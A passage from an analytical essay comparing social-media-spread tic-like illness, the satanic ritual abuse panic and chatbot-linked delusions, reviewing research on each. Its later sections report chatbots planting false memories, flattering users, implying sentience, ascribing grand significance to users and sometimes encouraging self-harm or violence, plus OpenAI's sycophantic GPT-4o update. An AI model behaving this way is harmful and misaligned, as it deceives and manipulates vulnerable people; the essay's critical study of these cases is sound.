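The details of the symptoms are better evidence. Swearing and rude gestures prove little, because most people already associate them with Tourette syndrome. Chance is a much less likely explanation for why seven of the patients shouted *Pommes* ("chips") or why 17 spoke their outbursts in an altered voice, both of which Zimmermann did. Seventeen had given their condition an old-fashioned German name such as Günter or Hildegard, and Zimmermann calls his "Gisela". Some matches could be coincidental, since the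 patients had 471 different vocal symptoms between them and the channel had 336 videos to compare them with. But it is unlikely that so many strangers would independently choose old-fashioned names for their condition.

The sex of the patients also fits with copying. In most countries, the great majority were girls and young women. Müller-Vahl and colleagues suggest this was because the most influential English-speaking model was a young woman on TikTok. In Hanover, where the model was a man, half the patients were male. Tourette syndrome might explain part of this, because it is more common in males and nearly half the Hanover patients had it. But seven of the 17 patients without it were male, still a much higher proportion than elsewhere.

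*Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* describes six teenage girls who suddenly developed tic-like behaviour after watching the same British TikTok creator. Some of them made movements and sounds specific to that creator.

### Clinics in other countries

The best-studied group outside Germany is in Calgary, Canada, where doctors keep a register of patients with tics. A 2021 study compared 20 patients who had the new behaviour with 270 who had Tourette syndrome. The 20 were 95% female, and their symptoms had begun at an average age of about 14. They had more severe symptoms and more anxiety and depression than the Tourette patients, and all of them had seen tic videos on social media.

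The share who had seen such videos was much lower in some other clinics, according to the figures that Gary and colleagues collected:

| Clinic | Patients | Female | Had seen tic content online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Australia | 22 | 100% | 18% |
| Catania, Italy | 11 | 73% | 36% |
| Birmingham, UK | 105 | 72% | 50% |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | 53 | 94% | 57% |
| Calgary, Canada | 20 | 95% | 100% |
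| Hanover, Germany | 32 | 50% | 100% (required for entry) |

These figures probably depend a good deal on how the doctors asked. In an earlier report on 28 Copenhagen patients, 23 of whom are among the 53 in the table, 96% had seen tic videos. If both figures are right, no more than eight of the 30 patients added later had seen any. Either the later cases spread in some other way, or the clinic recorded the answers differently.

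In an international register of 294 patients, which overlaps with several of these clinics, the share was 57%. The doctors who compiled it thought there might be two groups, one whose symptoms seemed to follow a model on social media and one with no apparent link to social media. The first group had more swearing and more complex outbursts, and their symptoms were more likely to disappear for a while.

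### Videos, stress, anxiety or better diagnosis?

In *A Call for Caution* (2022), Conelea, Bervoets and colleagues, a group of researchers, clinicians and people with tics, rejected much of Müller-Vahl's argument. They said her group had offered little data, had blamed climate anxiety and the pandemic without evidence, and had drawn too sharp a line between functional tics and Tourette syndrome. People with Tourette also imitate what they see, and girls with Tourette tend to develop it later and have more complex tics than boys. Conelea and colleagues also criticised her group for diagnosing people from their videos and for writing about "attention-seeking" behaviour, and reported that strangers online were now accusing people with tics of faking them.

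The criticism of the tone seems fair, especially since Müller-Vahl's own group regards the symptoms as involuntary. The later study of 32 patients supplied some of the missing data, and ordinary Tourette syndrome does not explain the shared phrases. But the study had no comparison group of healthy viewers, so it couldn't show that watching the videos raised anyone's risk.

Researchers in Calgary compared 35 patients with tic-like behaviour to Tourette patients and healthy people, and found no significant difference in how much tic content the three groups had seen. The videos could still explain why cases rose when they did and why the symptoms took this form. But if nearly everyone of a certain age has seen them, they can't explain why one teenager fell ill and another didn't, so something else must have made some viewers more vulnerable.

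Anxiety may contribute, since two-thirds of the patients in the international register had an anxiety disorder. But in Copenhagen, once researchers adjusted for age and sex, the patients had no more psychiatric conditions than people with Tourette syndrome. They differed far more in recent stress. Just before the behaviour began, 79% had a trigger such as bullying, exams or family conflict, compared with 14% of the Tourette patients. The real difference may be smaller, because the people asking about triggers generally had a diagnosis in mind, and a sudden onset is easier to connect with a particular event than a gradual one.

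The pandemic can't have started the German outbreak, because at least 19 of the 32 patients had symptoms before COVID-19 reached Germany. It may well have added to the wave elsewhere. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, a 2024 review, cites a 60% rise in new functional movement disorders among patients of American specialists during the first eight months of the pandemic. Only four of the 45 patients with these new disorders had tic-like behaviour, which suggests that stress increased functional disorders in general, while videos influenced which symptoms some people had.

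Doctors also became better at recognising the condition. The Hanover clinic later identified 71 Tourette patients, seen between 2002 and 2021, who had functional tics with no connection to social media. About one in ten of them had electrodes implanted in their brains before anyone realised that some of their tics were functional. So some of the apparent rise could be cases that doctors would once have missed. But at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, new functional cases rose from two before the pandemic to 17 afterwards, while new cases of ordinary tics barely changed (114 to 112). If relabelling explained the whole rise, new cases of ordinary tics should have fallen by about 15.

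Even in this period, some tic-like behaviour spread locally. When eight girls at a Minnesota high school developed it in 2021, public health investigators concluded that they had probably picked it up from one another rather than from videos.

The best explanation is that stress and existing vulnerability made some young people susceptible, and they picked up the symptoms from a video or a classmate. The copied phrases are strong evidence that patients in Hanover picked up their symptoms this way, but the evidence is much weaker for a patient in Sydney with no record of having seen such a video.

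### Whether the symptoms lasted

Most patients who were followed up improved. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Follow‐Up of Patients with Mass Social Media‐Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 of 53 Hanover patients about two years after their first assessment. Seven had recovered completely, 19 were better, four were unchanged and none was worse. Patients or their carers gave these ratings, and the 23 who didn't take part may have done less well. Patients who came to the clinic sooner after falling ill tended to improve more.

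Results were less encouraging elsewhere. In Calgary, a group of 83 patients improved on average over a year, but between 19% and 25% got worse in each six-month period. In a London group of 43 teenagers, about two-thirds improved or recovered, though many developed other functional symptoms. So although the symptoms usually faded, they lasted far longer than those of a typical gas scare.

Time online seems to have made little difference to recovery. Hanover patients who had cut their daily social media use reported an average improvement of 73%, compared with 65% among those who had increased it, and chance could easily produce that gap in so small a group. However, the researchers measured total time, and a patient could have stopped watching tic videos without spending less time online.

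### What a feed does that a chatbot does not

A recommendation feed is a stream of videos that software selects for each user. The software records which videos the user finishes, replays or comments on, and compares this with the behaviour of other users to predict which videos are most likely to keep the user watching. It shows those next, then uses the user's response to make the next prediction. A teenager who watches one tic video to the end may get several more the next day without searching for any.

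This could help symptoms spread in three ways. The first is reach. If one person in 10,000 were susceptible, a school the size of McMinnville's, with 1,825 students, would probably have no cases, but a channel with 2.2 million viewers would have about 220. Those cases would be scattered across the country, and each might look isolated to the local doctor.

A feed can also reach the people most likely to respond, even though it doesn't measure who is susceptible to tics. Someone who is anxious or already worried about their own twitches may watch such videos for longer, and so be shown more of them. Because the videos come from several creators, the behaviour may start to look common. If it spreads by complex contagion, seeing several people do it would matter more than seeing the same video repeatedly.

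Popular videos also tend to show an exaggerated version of the illness. *Tourette syndrome research highlights from 2021* describes an analysis of popular "Tourette" videos on TikTok, over half of which included obscene words or gestures and 22% of which showed someone throwing objects.

It is uncertain how much social media feeds contributed. The Hanover researchers asked patients what they had watched but did not examine their viewing records. Zimmermann also appeared on television and sold shirts printed with his best-known outbursts, so a teenager could easily have come across him without a feed. Some patients may also have passed symptoms to others, since 11 of the 32 had shown their own on social media, but Fremer and colleagues did not trace any new case to one of those videos.

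A text or voice chatbot can reach as many people as a social media feed, but it usually doesn't show them a person with symptoms to imitate. It can describe a tic, but users don't see or hear someone they admire having one. Users also can't see one another's conversations, so one user's symptoms don't become a model for others. The evidence from Hanover suggests that a chatbot alone is unlikely to lead hundreds of people to shout the same phrases. AI-generated videos of people with tics could provide a model, but they would still need something like a feed to reach an audience.

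A chatbot does provide personal attention, which may matter more once somebody is ill. Eighteen of the 32 Hanover patients received extra care, recognition or attention because of their symptoms, and 19 had privileges such as permission to leave the classroom whenever they wanted. Hartung and colleagues found that patients improved more if such benefits had stopped. The improvement may have come first, because parents and teachers naturally withdraw special treatment from someone who has recovered. But if attention does help to keep the symptoms going, a chatbot could keep responding sympathetically to every new twitch long after a parent or friend had begun to tire of it.

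A chatbot could also affect how soon a patient gets the right diagnosis. A sycophantic one would tend to agree with a teenager who had already decided they had Tourette syndrome. But doctors had given nearly all the Hanover patients that same wrong diagnosis, and a chatbot that asked when the tics began and whether they started suddenly might have led some of them to see a specialist sooner.

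## Ritual abuse allegations and the affirming interviewer

In the 1980s and early 1990s, hundreds of people in the United States and Britain told very similar stories of satanic cults that raped children, bred babies for sacrifice and ate the dead. Investigators searched for these cults for years and found none. The people who fell ill in factories, schools and tic clinics had usually seen or heard of somebody else with the symptoms, but the cult stories mostly took shape in private conversations with a therapist, social worker or police officer. Of the past episodes, this is the closest to what people fear from chatbots, because a sympathetic listener helped to produce many of the false accounts.

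### From a psychiatrist's office to police seminars

The Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his patient Michelle Smith, whom he later married, wrote the bestseller *Michelle Remembers* (1980). During therapy with Pazder, Smith had come to believe that satanists abused her as a child. The book presented her memories as fact, but nobody who investigated them could confirm them.

In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, accused a teacher at the McMartin preschool of molesting her son. Social workers interviewed other children from the school, and some of the children described satanic rituals in underground tunnels. Prosecutors charged members of the family that ran the school with hundreds of acts of abuse. The case lasted seven years and ended without a conviction.

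Meanwhile, professionals had begun to teach one another how to recognise ritual abuse. Kenneth Lanning, the FBI's specialist in sexual crimes against children, attended many of their conferences. His *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992) describes seminars of one to three days, often with the same speakers. The speakers mixed real events, such as vandalism in cemeteries, with claims about human sacrifice, and showed tapes of tabloid television programmes as evidence. Pazder lectured in Richmond, Virginia, in 1987. At one national conference, Lanning watched more than 100 people copy down a list of 29 symptoms of satanic abuse in preschool children, which apparently included a preoccupation with urine and faeces.

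Police officers also photocopied unsigned handouts and passed them on. Some handouts listed eight satanic holidays and others as many as 110. Some added that satanists might celebrate a few days early or late. With one day's leeway on either side, 110 holidays could cover 330 days of the year, so almost any date would look suspicious.

Books and television were therefore a common source of the story, and therapists and police officers also passed it from person to person. Clients who had never met could be talking to listeners who had learned the same story.

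### How an interviewer gets the expected answer

Lanning thought that most leading questions were honest attempts to find out what had happened. But he saw well-meaning adults reward and even bribe children for more details. Adults also filled gaps in a child's account with their own assumptions and repeated these until the child accepted them. He called the result "intervenor contagion".

In *More than suggestion*, Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998) tested some of these methods, taken from transcripts of the McMartin case, on preschool children who had met a visitor in their classroom. The interviewers asked 30 children only suggestive questions, which contain the answer the interviewer seems to want. With another 36, they used the McMartin techniques as well. The children who heard only suggestive questions made 17% of the possible false accusations against the visitor, while the other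 group made 58%.

*How Sexual Abuse Interviews Go Astray* (Wood, 2000) lists the four kinds of interviewing technique that Garven and colleagues considered harmful: suggestive questions, social influence, reinforcement, and removal from direct experience. Social influence includes telling a child what other children have already said. Reinforcement means praising the wanted answer or showing disappointment at any other. An interviewer removes a child from direct experience by, for example, inviting the child to pretend or guess. Repeating a question can also pressure a child, who may conclude that the first answer was wrong.

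Garven and colleagues thought that influence and reinforcement had more effect than suggestive questions alone. The large difference between the groups is consistent with that, but the interviewers combined the techniques, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A false accusation against a classroom visitor is also very different from a memory of murder, which no experiment could ethically try to plant in a child.

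*Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, by Goodman, Qin and colleagues, describes a study of whether children could have made up the satanic stories without help. As part of a government-funded project, the American psychologists asked children aged 3 to 16 about the devil, witches, horror films and occult symbols. None described sexual abuse by satanists, though many knew pieces of the story. One three-year-old said that somebody tempted by the devil would stab people and eat them, and an eleven-year-old mentioned burning lambs. Goodman and colleagues concluded that children were unlikely to invent such abuse on their own, but that a coercive interviewer might build an accusation out of what they knew. For ethical reasons, they never asked the children directly about satanic abuse, so some may have known more than they revealed.

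### The search for the cults

Lanning first heard of these cases in 1983 and tended to believe them. Over the following years he advised on several hundred. Police dug where witnesses said cults had buried their victims, but found no bodies or other physical evidence of killings. Lanning granted that two or three people might commit a ritual murder and escape detection, but he doubted that a conspiracy of thousands could, because sooner or later somebody would quarrel with the others or make a deal with the police.

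People who had never met told the same story. Believers thought this was their best evidence, but Lanning thought it was the main reason to doubt the allegations. He pointed out that people who claim to have been aboard alien spacecraft also give similar descriptions of the aliens. Agreement among witnesses is strong evidence only if they are independent, and witnesses whose therapists had been to the same seminars were not. By the same reasoning, if one chatbot had confirmed the suspicions of a thousand people, they would not count as a thousand independent witnesses.

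In Britain, the Department of Health commissioned an inquiry from the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine. In *Extent and Nature of Organised and Ritual Abuse* (1994), she estimated that the authorities in England and Wales saw about 242 cases of organised child abuse a year, about 21 of which involved allegations of ritual. She examined 84 such allegations from a four-year period and found evidence of ritual in three. The three cases were all different, and in each the man at the centre had made up the ritual. La Fontaine later explained in *The Controversy over Satanic Ritual Abuse* (1997) that none involved devil worship or human sacrifice.

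In the cases for which La Fontaine had detailed records, she found that adults had put together most of the stories attributed to the children, using repeated interviews, informal conversations and the children's behaviour, which was often very disturbed. She also found that evangelical Christians were prominent among the campaign's supporters at first, and that support later came from psychotherapists influenced by American "experts".

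Goodman and colleagues surveyed American clinicians about cases from the 1980s. Of the 6,910 who replied, 13% had met at least one adult who reported ritual abuse in childhood, and 11% had met a child who reported it. But a very small group accounted for most of the reports. About 30 clinicians each claimed more than a hundred cases of ritual abuse or other abuse connected with religion. Specialists receive more referrals, and the survey deliberately included extra psychiatrists who specialised in dissociative disorders, which disrupt memory or identity. Even so, the lopsided distribution suggests that some clinicians helped produce the stories they heard.

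### The abuse that was real

None of these inquiries found that the children were safe. La Fontaine had evidence that some of the children in her study had been sexually abused, including in the three cases with rituals. Waterhouse (1994) reported La Fontaine's findings under the headline *Satanic abuse dismissed as 'myth' by government inquiry*. This was accurate about the cults, but someone who read only the headline could have thought that none of the children had been abused.

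Goodman and colleagues found no hard evidence of large satanic cults, although a few people acting alone or in pairs had used satanic themes while abusing children. They found much better evidence of abuse connected with ordinary religion. In one case, a 14-year-old boy lost an eye in an exorcism, and a court convicted the minister. Clinicians also described 177 cases in which the alleged abuser was a priest, minister or other religious professional, and 94% of these involved sexual abuse.

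Allegations of satanic abuse could make real abuse harder to prosecute. Lanning worried that child molesters were going free because nobody could also prove the claims of cannibalism and a nationwide conspiracy. He objected to people who believed everything a child said and to people who dismissed a whole account because part of it was false.

### The dispute over recovered memories

Many of the adults had no memory of a cult until they entered therapy, often for depression, an eating disorder or another problem with no apparent explanation. Some therapists believed that these patients' minds had repressed the abuse, keeping it out of memory because it was too painful. La Fontaine (1997) describes therapists who thought they had to believe patients to avoid traumatizing them further. Others held the more traditional view that a memory can be emotionally real to a patient without being factually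 true.

Sceptics pointed out that the memories tended to appear after hypnosis or regression therapy, in which a therapist encourages the patient to relive childhood. Several patients later sued their therapists for creating false memories. The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz, whom Lanning quotes, considered hypnosis the most efficient way to produce them. He noted that false memories often start out hazy and that people are not fully convinced of them at first, but may come to defend them vigorously with social support. This growing confidence resembles a delusional spiral, although Dietz distinguished such memories from delusions.

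Experiments have since shown that false memories of childhood are fairly easy to create. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) summarises the best known, in which psychologists suggested to adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. A quarter of the participants reported a false memory of it, as did 35% in a larger replication. Across eight such studies, with 423 participants, the average was 30%. It rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details and participants had to imagine the event without seeing a photograph of it.

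But a memory of being lost in a mall is much more ordinary than one of taking part in a human sacrifice. We also can't tell from an experimental average whether a particular patient's memory is false. Lanning thought that very young children might remember severe abuse inaccurately, so a horrifying but impossible story could be a sign that something terrible had happened. He may have been right in some cases, but if this were used as a rule, accurate and inaccurate stories would both count as evidence of abuse.

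The survey by Goodman and colleagues included 43 cases that depended on repressed memories. In 68% of them, the client had been diagnosed with multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several identities. The clinicians overwhelmingly believed the stories. Their belief in the ritual or religious parts was related to how many bizarre features a case had and how young the victim had been, but not to how much evidence there was. This suggests that a patient with no evidence for the cult was as likely to be believed as one who had some, though the survey can't settle whether people repress memories of trauma.

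### Chatbots that planted false memories

Chan and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her work on false memory, tested a chatbot as an interviewer. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter of the participants then took a memory test without being interviewed. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

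Some participants answered these questions in a written survey and some answered a chatbot with a fixed script. The rest talked to a chatbot that commented on their answers using GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. When a participant accepted the false detail about the car, this chatbot praised them and added that the camera might have recorded the robbers' faces. The researchers tested everyone's memory that day and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered as true.

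| Type of interview | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the scripted chatbot's results did not differ significantly from the survey's, so there is little sign that merely talking to a machine made people more suggestible. The comments seem to have made the difference. Loftus made a similar point in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, saying that giving people feedback on their answers will affect them.

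The researchers had also told the chatbot to contradict people who rejected a false detail, by saying that their answer was out of line with the evidence or with what most people said. One participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing one. Chan and colleagues explain their results partly by sycophancy, but a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there was no tattoo. Theirs behaved more like the McMartin interviewers, who had an answer in mind and pressured children to give it.

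The chatbot also had instructions to confirm correct answers, but the people it interviewed were no more confident in their true memories than people who had no interview. The chatbot's agreement may therefore have mattered less than the false details that came with it.

The results a week later are less worrying than they first appear, because the gap in false memories between the chatbot group and people who had no interview shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. Chan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's false memories were more stable, since their number barely changed, but the number almost doubled among people without an interview. Those people had met the false details only in the first memory test, which asked, for instance, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so the questions alone may have given some of them false memories.

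The GPT-4 group also scored about twice as high for confidence in false memories as the group without an interview, but part of this difference comes from the scoring. Anyone who reported a false memory scored one to three points for it, but the group without an interview averaged less than half a point, so people with no false memories must have counted as zero. A group with more false memories would therefore score higher even if its members were no more confident in them.

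*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by several of the same researchers, had 180 people read an article. Some of them then read a misleading summary of it or talked with a chatbot that slipped in false information. The misleading conversations produced more false recollections than the misleading summaries. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the researchers tested people's memory straight away, on material that came from a single source and had no personal importance to them. People may be harder to mislead about their own lives, or when they can check a claim elsewhere.

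Images can have a similar effect without a conversation. In an experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at photographs and later saw either the originals again or versions altered by AI. Those who saw AI-generated videos of the altered photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. Unlike a private conversation, a single video could give the same false memory to everyone who watched it.

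### Who leads the conversation

In all three experiments, the researchers chose the falsehood, so everyone who was misled was misled in the same direction. The experiments are therefore a fair model of the therapists and social workers who went looking for satanic cults, but a poor one of a sycophantic chatbot, which might help one user remember a cult and another remember an alien spacecraft.

A shared script would have to come from somewhere else. Users could supply it if a rumour in the news had already led many of them to suspect the same thing. The model could also supply some of it, since certain themes recur in chatbots' conversations with different people, as they did in Spiralism, a belief system that users and chatbots developed together. In the American survey, a small number of clinicians accounted for most of the ritual abuse reports. A popular model that became biased towards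 one false idea during training could have a similar influence on millions of users.

Therapists also spread the stories in ways that a chatbot ordinarily does not. Some called the police, and others spoke at conferences or wrote books. Patients heard one another's accounts in group therapy and support groups. A chatbot user who comes to believe that a cult exists has to find other people to tell, and they may be less ready to agree than the chatbot was.

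The research that followed these cases greatly improved the way professionals question children. *When Interviewing Children* (Saywitz, Lyon and Goodman, 2017) describes the field as close to consensus on the basic strategies after thirty years of research. Developers could borrow some of these strategies for chatbots. Rules against leading questions would have prevented much of what happened in the experiment with the robbery video. They would do less about sycophancy, because a chatbot that never suggests anything can still confirm a false memory the user already has.

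## Delusions among individual chatbot users, 2025–2026

In 2025, psychiatrists began to report patients who had become deluded while using ordinary commercial chatbots. Nobody had set up these chatbots to deceive people, unlike the ones researchers used in the memory experiments. Newspapers called these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Some researchers prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than an illness.

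### A woman who tried to reach her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented cases, from the University of California, San Francisco. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania had worked on large language models, so she knew more than most people about how chatbots produce answers. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After going without sleep, she began to hope that a chatbot could bring him back in digital form.

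In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González quotes a chatbot telling a woman "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something." She came to believe that she was communicating with her brother through the chatbot, became agitated and went into hospital. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic drugs. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the drugs, resumed the stimulants she took for attention deficit disorder and continued to use chatbots heavily. She needed a second, shorter hospital stay.

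Her doctors could read the conversations instead of relying on her memory of them. The logs leave little doubt that the chatbot reinforced her belief. But the hope of reviving her brother began with her, and stimulants and lack of sleep can each bring on psychosis without a chatbot.

The relapse doesn't show whether chatbot use caused the delusions either. When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they sometimes stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away. If the symptom returns when the patient takes the drug again, that can be further evidence that the drug is the cause. But in this case, heavy chatbot use was only one of three things that had changed before the delusions came back. López González reports that doctors don't yet know whether such use leads to psychosis or is an early sign of it.

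### The GPT-4o updates of spring 2025

Many of the reported cases involve GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024 and then updated repeatedly. Several changes came close together in the spring of 2025:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 March | An update to GPT-4o. Early testers thought it understood better what users meant but hadn't said. |
| 10 April | ChatGPT could now draw on all of a user's past conversations, not only on a list of saved facts. |
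| 24–25 April | A further update to GPT-4o, which turned out to be markedly more sycophantic. |
| 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the problem. |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. |

The public had little warning of the sycophantic update. In its release notes for 25 April, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the new version had flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

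OpenAI traced much of this to how it had trained the update. It had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This reward, together with other changes that had each looked useful when tested separately, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

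Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and asking users whether they like the answers is a poor way to detect it.

This update doesn't fully explain the delusions, because it lasted less than a week and many of the conversations that went wrong lasted for months. ChatGPT also remained sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the update. The company went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and its staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in that model "for a while".

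The memory feature stayed, so it could have contributed for much longer. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI presented it as a way to make answers more relevant and personal. OpenAI later said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. Memory was also involved in the case that Jutla and colleagues described.

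The staggered release of ChatGPT's new memory offered a way to test this. Paying users got it on 10 April and free users on 3 June (Willison, 2025). The two groups differ in other ways, but a researcher with access to OpenAI's records could have checked whether signs of delusion rose among paying users during those eight weeks and among free users only afterwards.

The episode also shows how a change to one chatbot can affect many people at once. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI changed how the chatbot treated them. The change took two days, and the company reversed it almost as fast. No therapist involved in the ritual-abuse panic reached so many people, and nobody could have undone those therapists' training within days.

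### How a user and a chatbot could amplify each other

Pierre's comparison with folie à deux does not explain how a belief grows when neither side starts out with a full-blown delusion. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a feedback loop they call bidirectional belief amplification.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues seem to be leaving him out. The chatbot bases its answer on the whole conversation and anything stored in its memory about him, so a suspicious message makes a suspicious answer more likely. The answer is fluent and confident, and it seems to come from a well-informed outsider. Like most people, he gives extra weight to whatever fits what he already thinks. He grows more certain and writes something more suspicious, which the chatbot then draws on for its next answer.

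A friend might also take his side at first, but would probably disagree eventually or get tired of the subject. Chatbots tend to back down when a user challenges them, and a user who dislikes the chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation. The man may also feel closer to the chatbot and see less of the people who could have told him that nobody was invited to lunch.

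Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be most dangerous for people who are already vulnerable. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a companion that can't reject them. People with psychiatric conditions are also lonely more often. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

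They tested the idea by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a user with a set level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, some of which reinforced paranoia while others asked questions. Every conversation began with a complaint about not being invited to lunch and ran for ten turns. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

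Across 300 conversations, each side's paranoia predicted the other's, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. If the user became one point more paranoid, the chatbot's reply would therefore add about 0.17 of a point (0.45 × 0.37) to the user's paranoia. That effect alone would fade within a few exchanges. Suspicion would keep growing only if much of at least one side's earlier suspicion also persisted, which is plausible when the whole conversation stays on the screen.

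The researchers assumed part of what the simulation was meant to test, because they told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The "user" was also a language model, and may have been as inclined to agree as the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation can't reveal much about how people think, and call many parts of their proposal speculative. They also cite a study that fits poorly with their emphasis on emotional attachment. In that study, people answered general-knowledge questions with a chatbot's help, and their willingness to change their minds depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was.

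Not all models go along with a user's delusions. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Korean for "What is 'AI psychosis'?"), describes an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, who gave five leading models simulated conversations in which a delusion gradually deepened. Some models became less safe as the conversation went on, but others intervened more firmly. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that three versions of ChatGPT all often responded badly to messages that a psychotic person might write, though GPT-5 did better than the free version.

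### What 19 users' conversations contained

Real conversations are better evidence than simulated ones, but few people share months of private messages with researchers. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained such messages from 19 users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some had answered a survey about chatbots and harm, and others came through the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. A few had already told their stories to journalists.

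The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so some must have been extremely long. About four in five conversations were with GPT-4o, although the researchers couldn't identify the model used by nine of the users.

One user believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide. This user talked of killing the company's employees and died by suicide while still exchanging messages with a chatbot. Another engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot, asked it for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, and pasted the text into a series of new conversations. The chatbot told this user that they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A third discussed new discoveries in mathematics and physics, tried to found a church, and wrote at length as its prophet.

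The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing romantic interest or dismissing contrary evidence. They couldn't label so many messages by hand, so they gave each one, along with the three before it, to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored how well each code fitted the message from 0 to 10. A score of seven or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm required at least nine.

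The researchers then labelled 560 of the messages themselves. The model's labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.61 among the human labellers. Agreement was much lower for some codes, and was barely above chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. When two researchers checked all 133 messages that the model had flagged for violent thoughts, they found such thoughts in only 82.

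Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that their latest thought was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Chatbots also claimed in 3.6% of messages that other people admired the user.

Moore and colleagues classify more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic in one passage and more than 80% in another. Their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of messages and which good listeners also do. The figure for grand significance is better evidence than either total that something was wrong.

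All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship or love for it. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot could equally be the ones who both write romantic messages and stay longer.

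The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged these acts or pointed to outside help 56% of the time and encouraged or facilitated them about 10% of the time. They discouraged violence after only 17% of messages expressing violent thoughts. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often they encouraged it.

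These rates come only from people who had reported harm or whose families had, and the researchers left out logs that contained no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't show that chatbots had behaved differently with these 19 people than with other heavy users, such as a novelist writing about a sentient machine. One participant had begun by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters. A few people with tens of thousands of messages could also have strongly affected the averages.

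The logs are more useful for seeing what the delusions had in common. Nine users discussed whether AI was sentient, and nine developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Six performed rituals, four thought they had supernatural powers, and three felt that somebody was watching them. The beliefs they shared were mostly about the chatbot itself. Two of these users could probably have agreed that their chatbots had become sentient, but their theories of physics would have had much less in common.

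Morrin and colleagues, whose results Lee summarises, analysed 185 reports of harm from chatbots. Of these, 102 involved delusional beliefs, and in 47 of those the person believed that the AI was conscious. About 20% of the people who sent in reports had started using chatbots for companionship and 18% for emotional support, but nearly as many had wanted help with creative projects, leisure, work or study, so the problem isn't confined to people who go to a chatbot for comfort. However, nobody verified the reports, and publicity about sentient chatbots may have made people with that belief more likely to come forward.

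### How common are these delusions?

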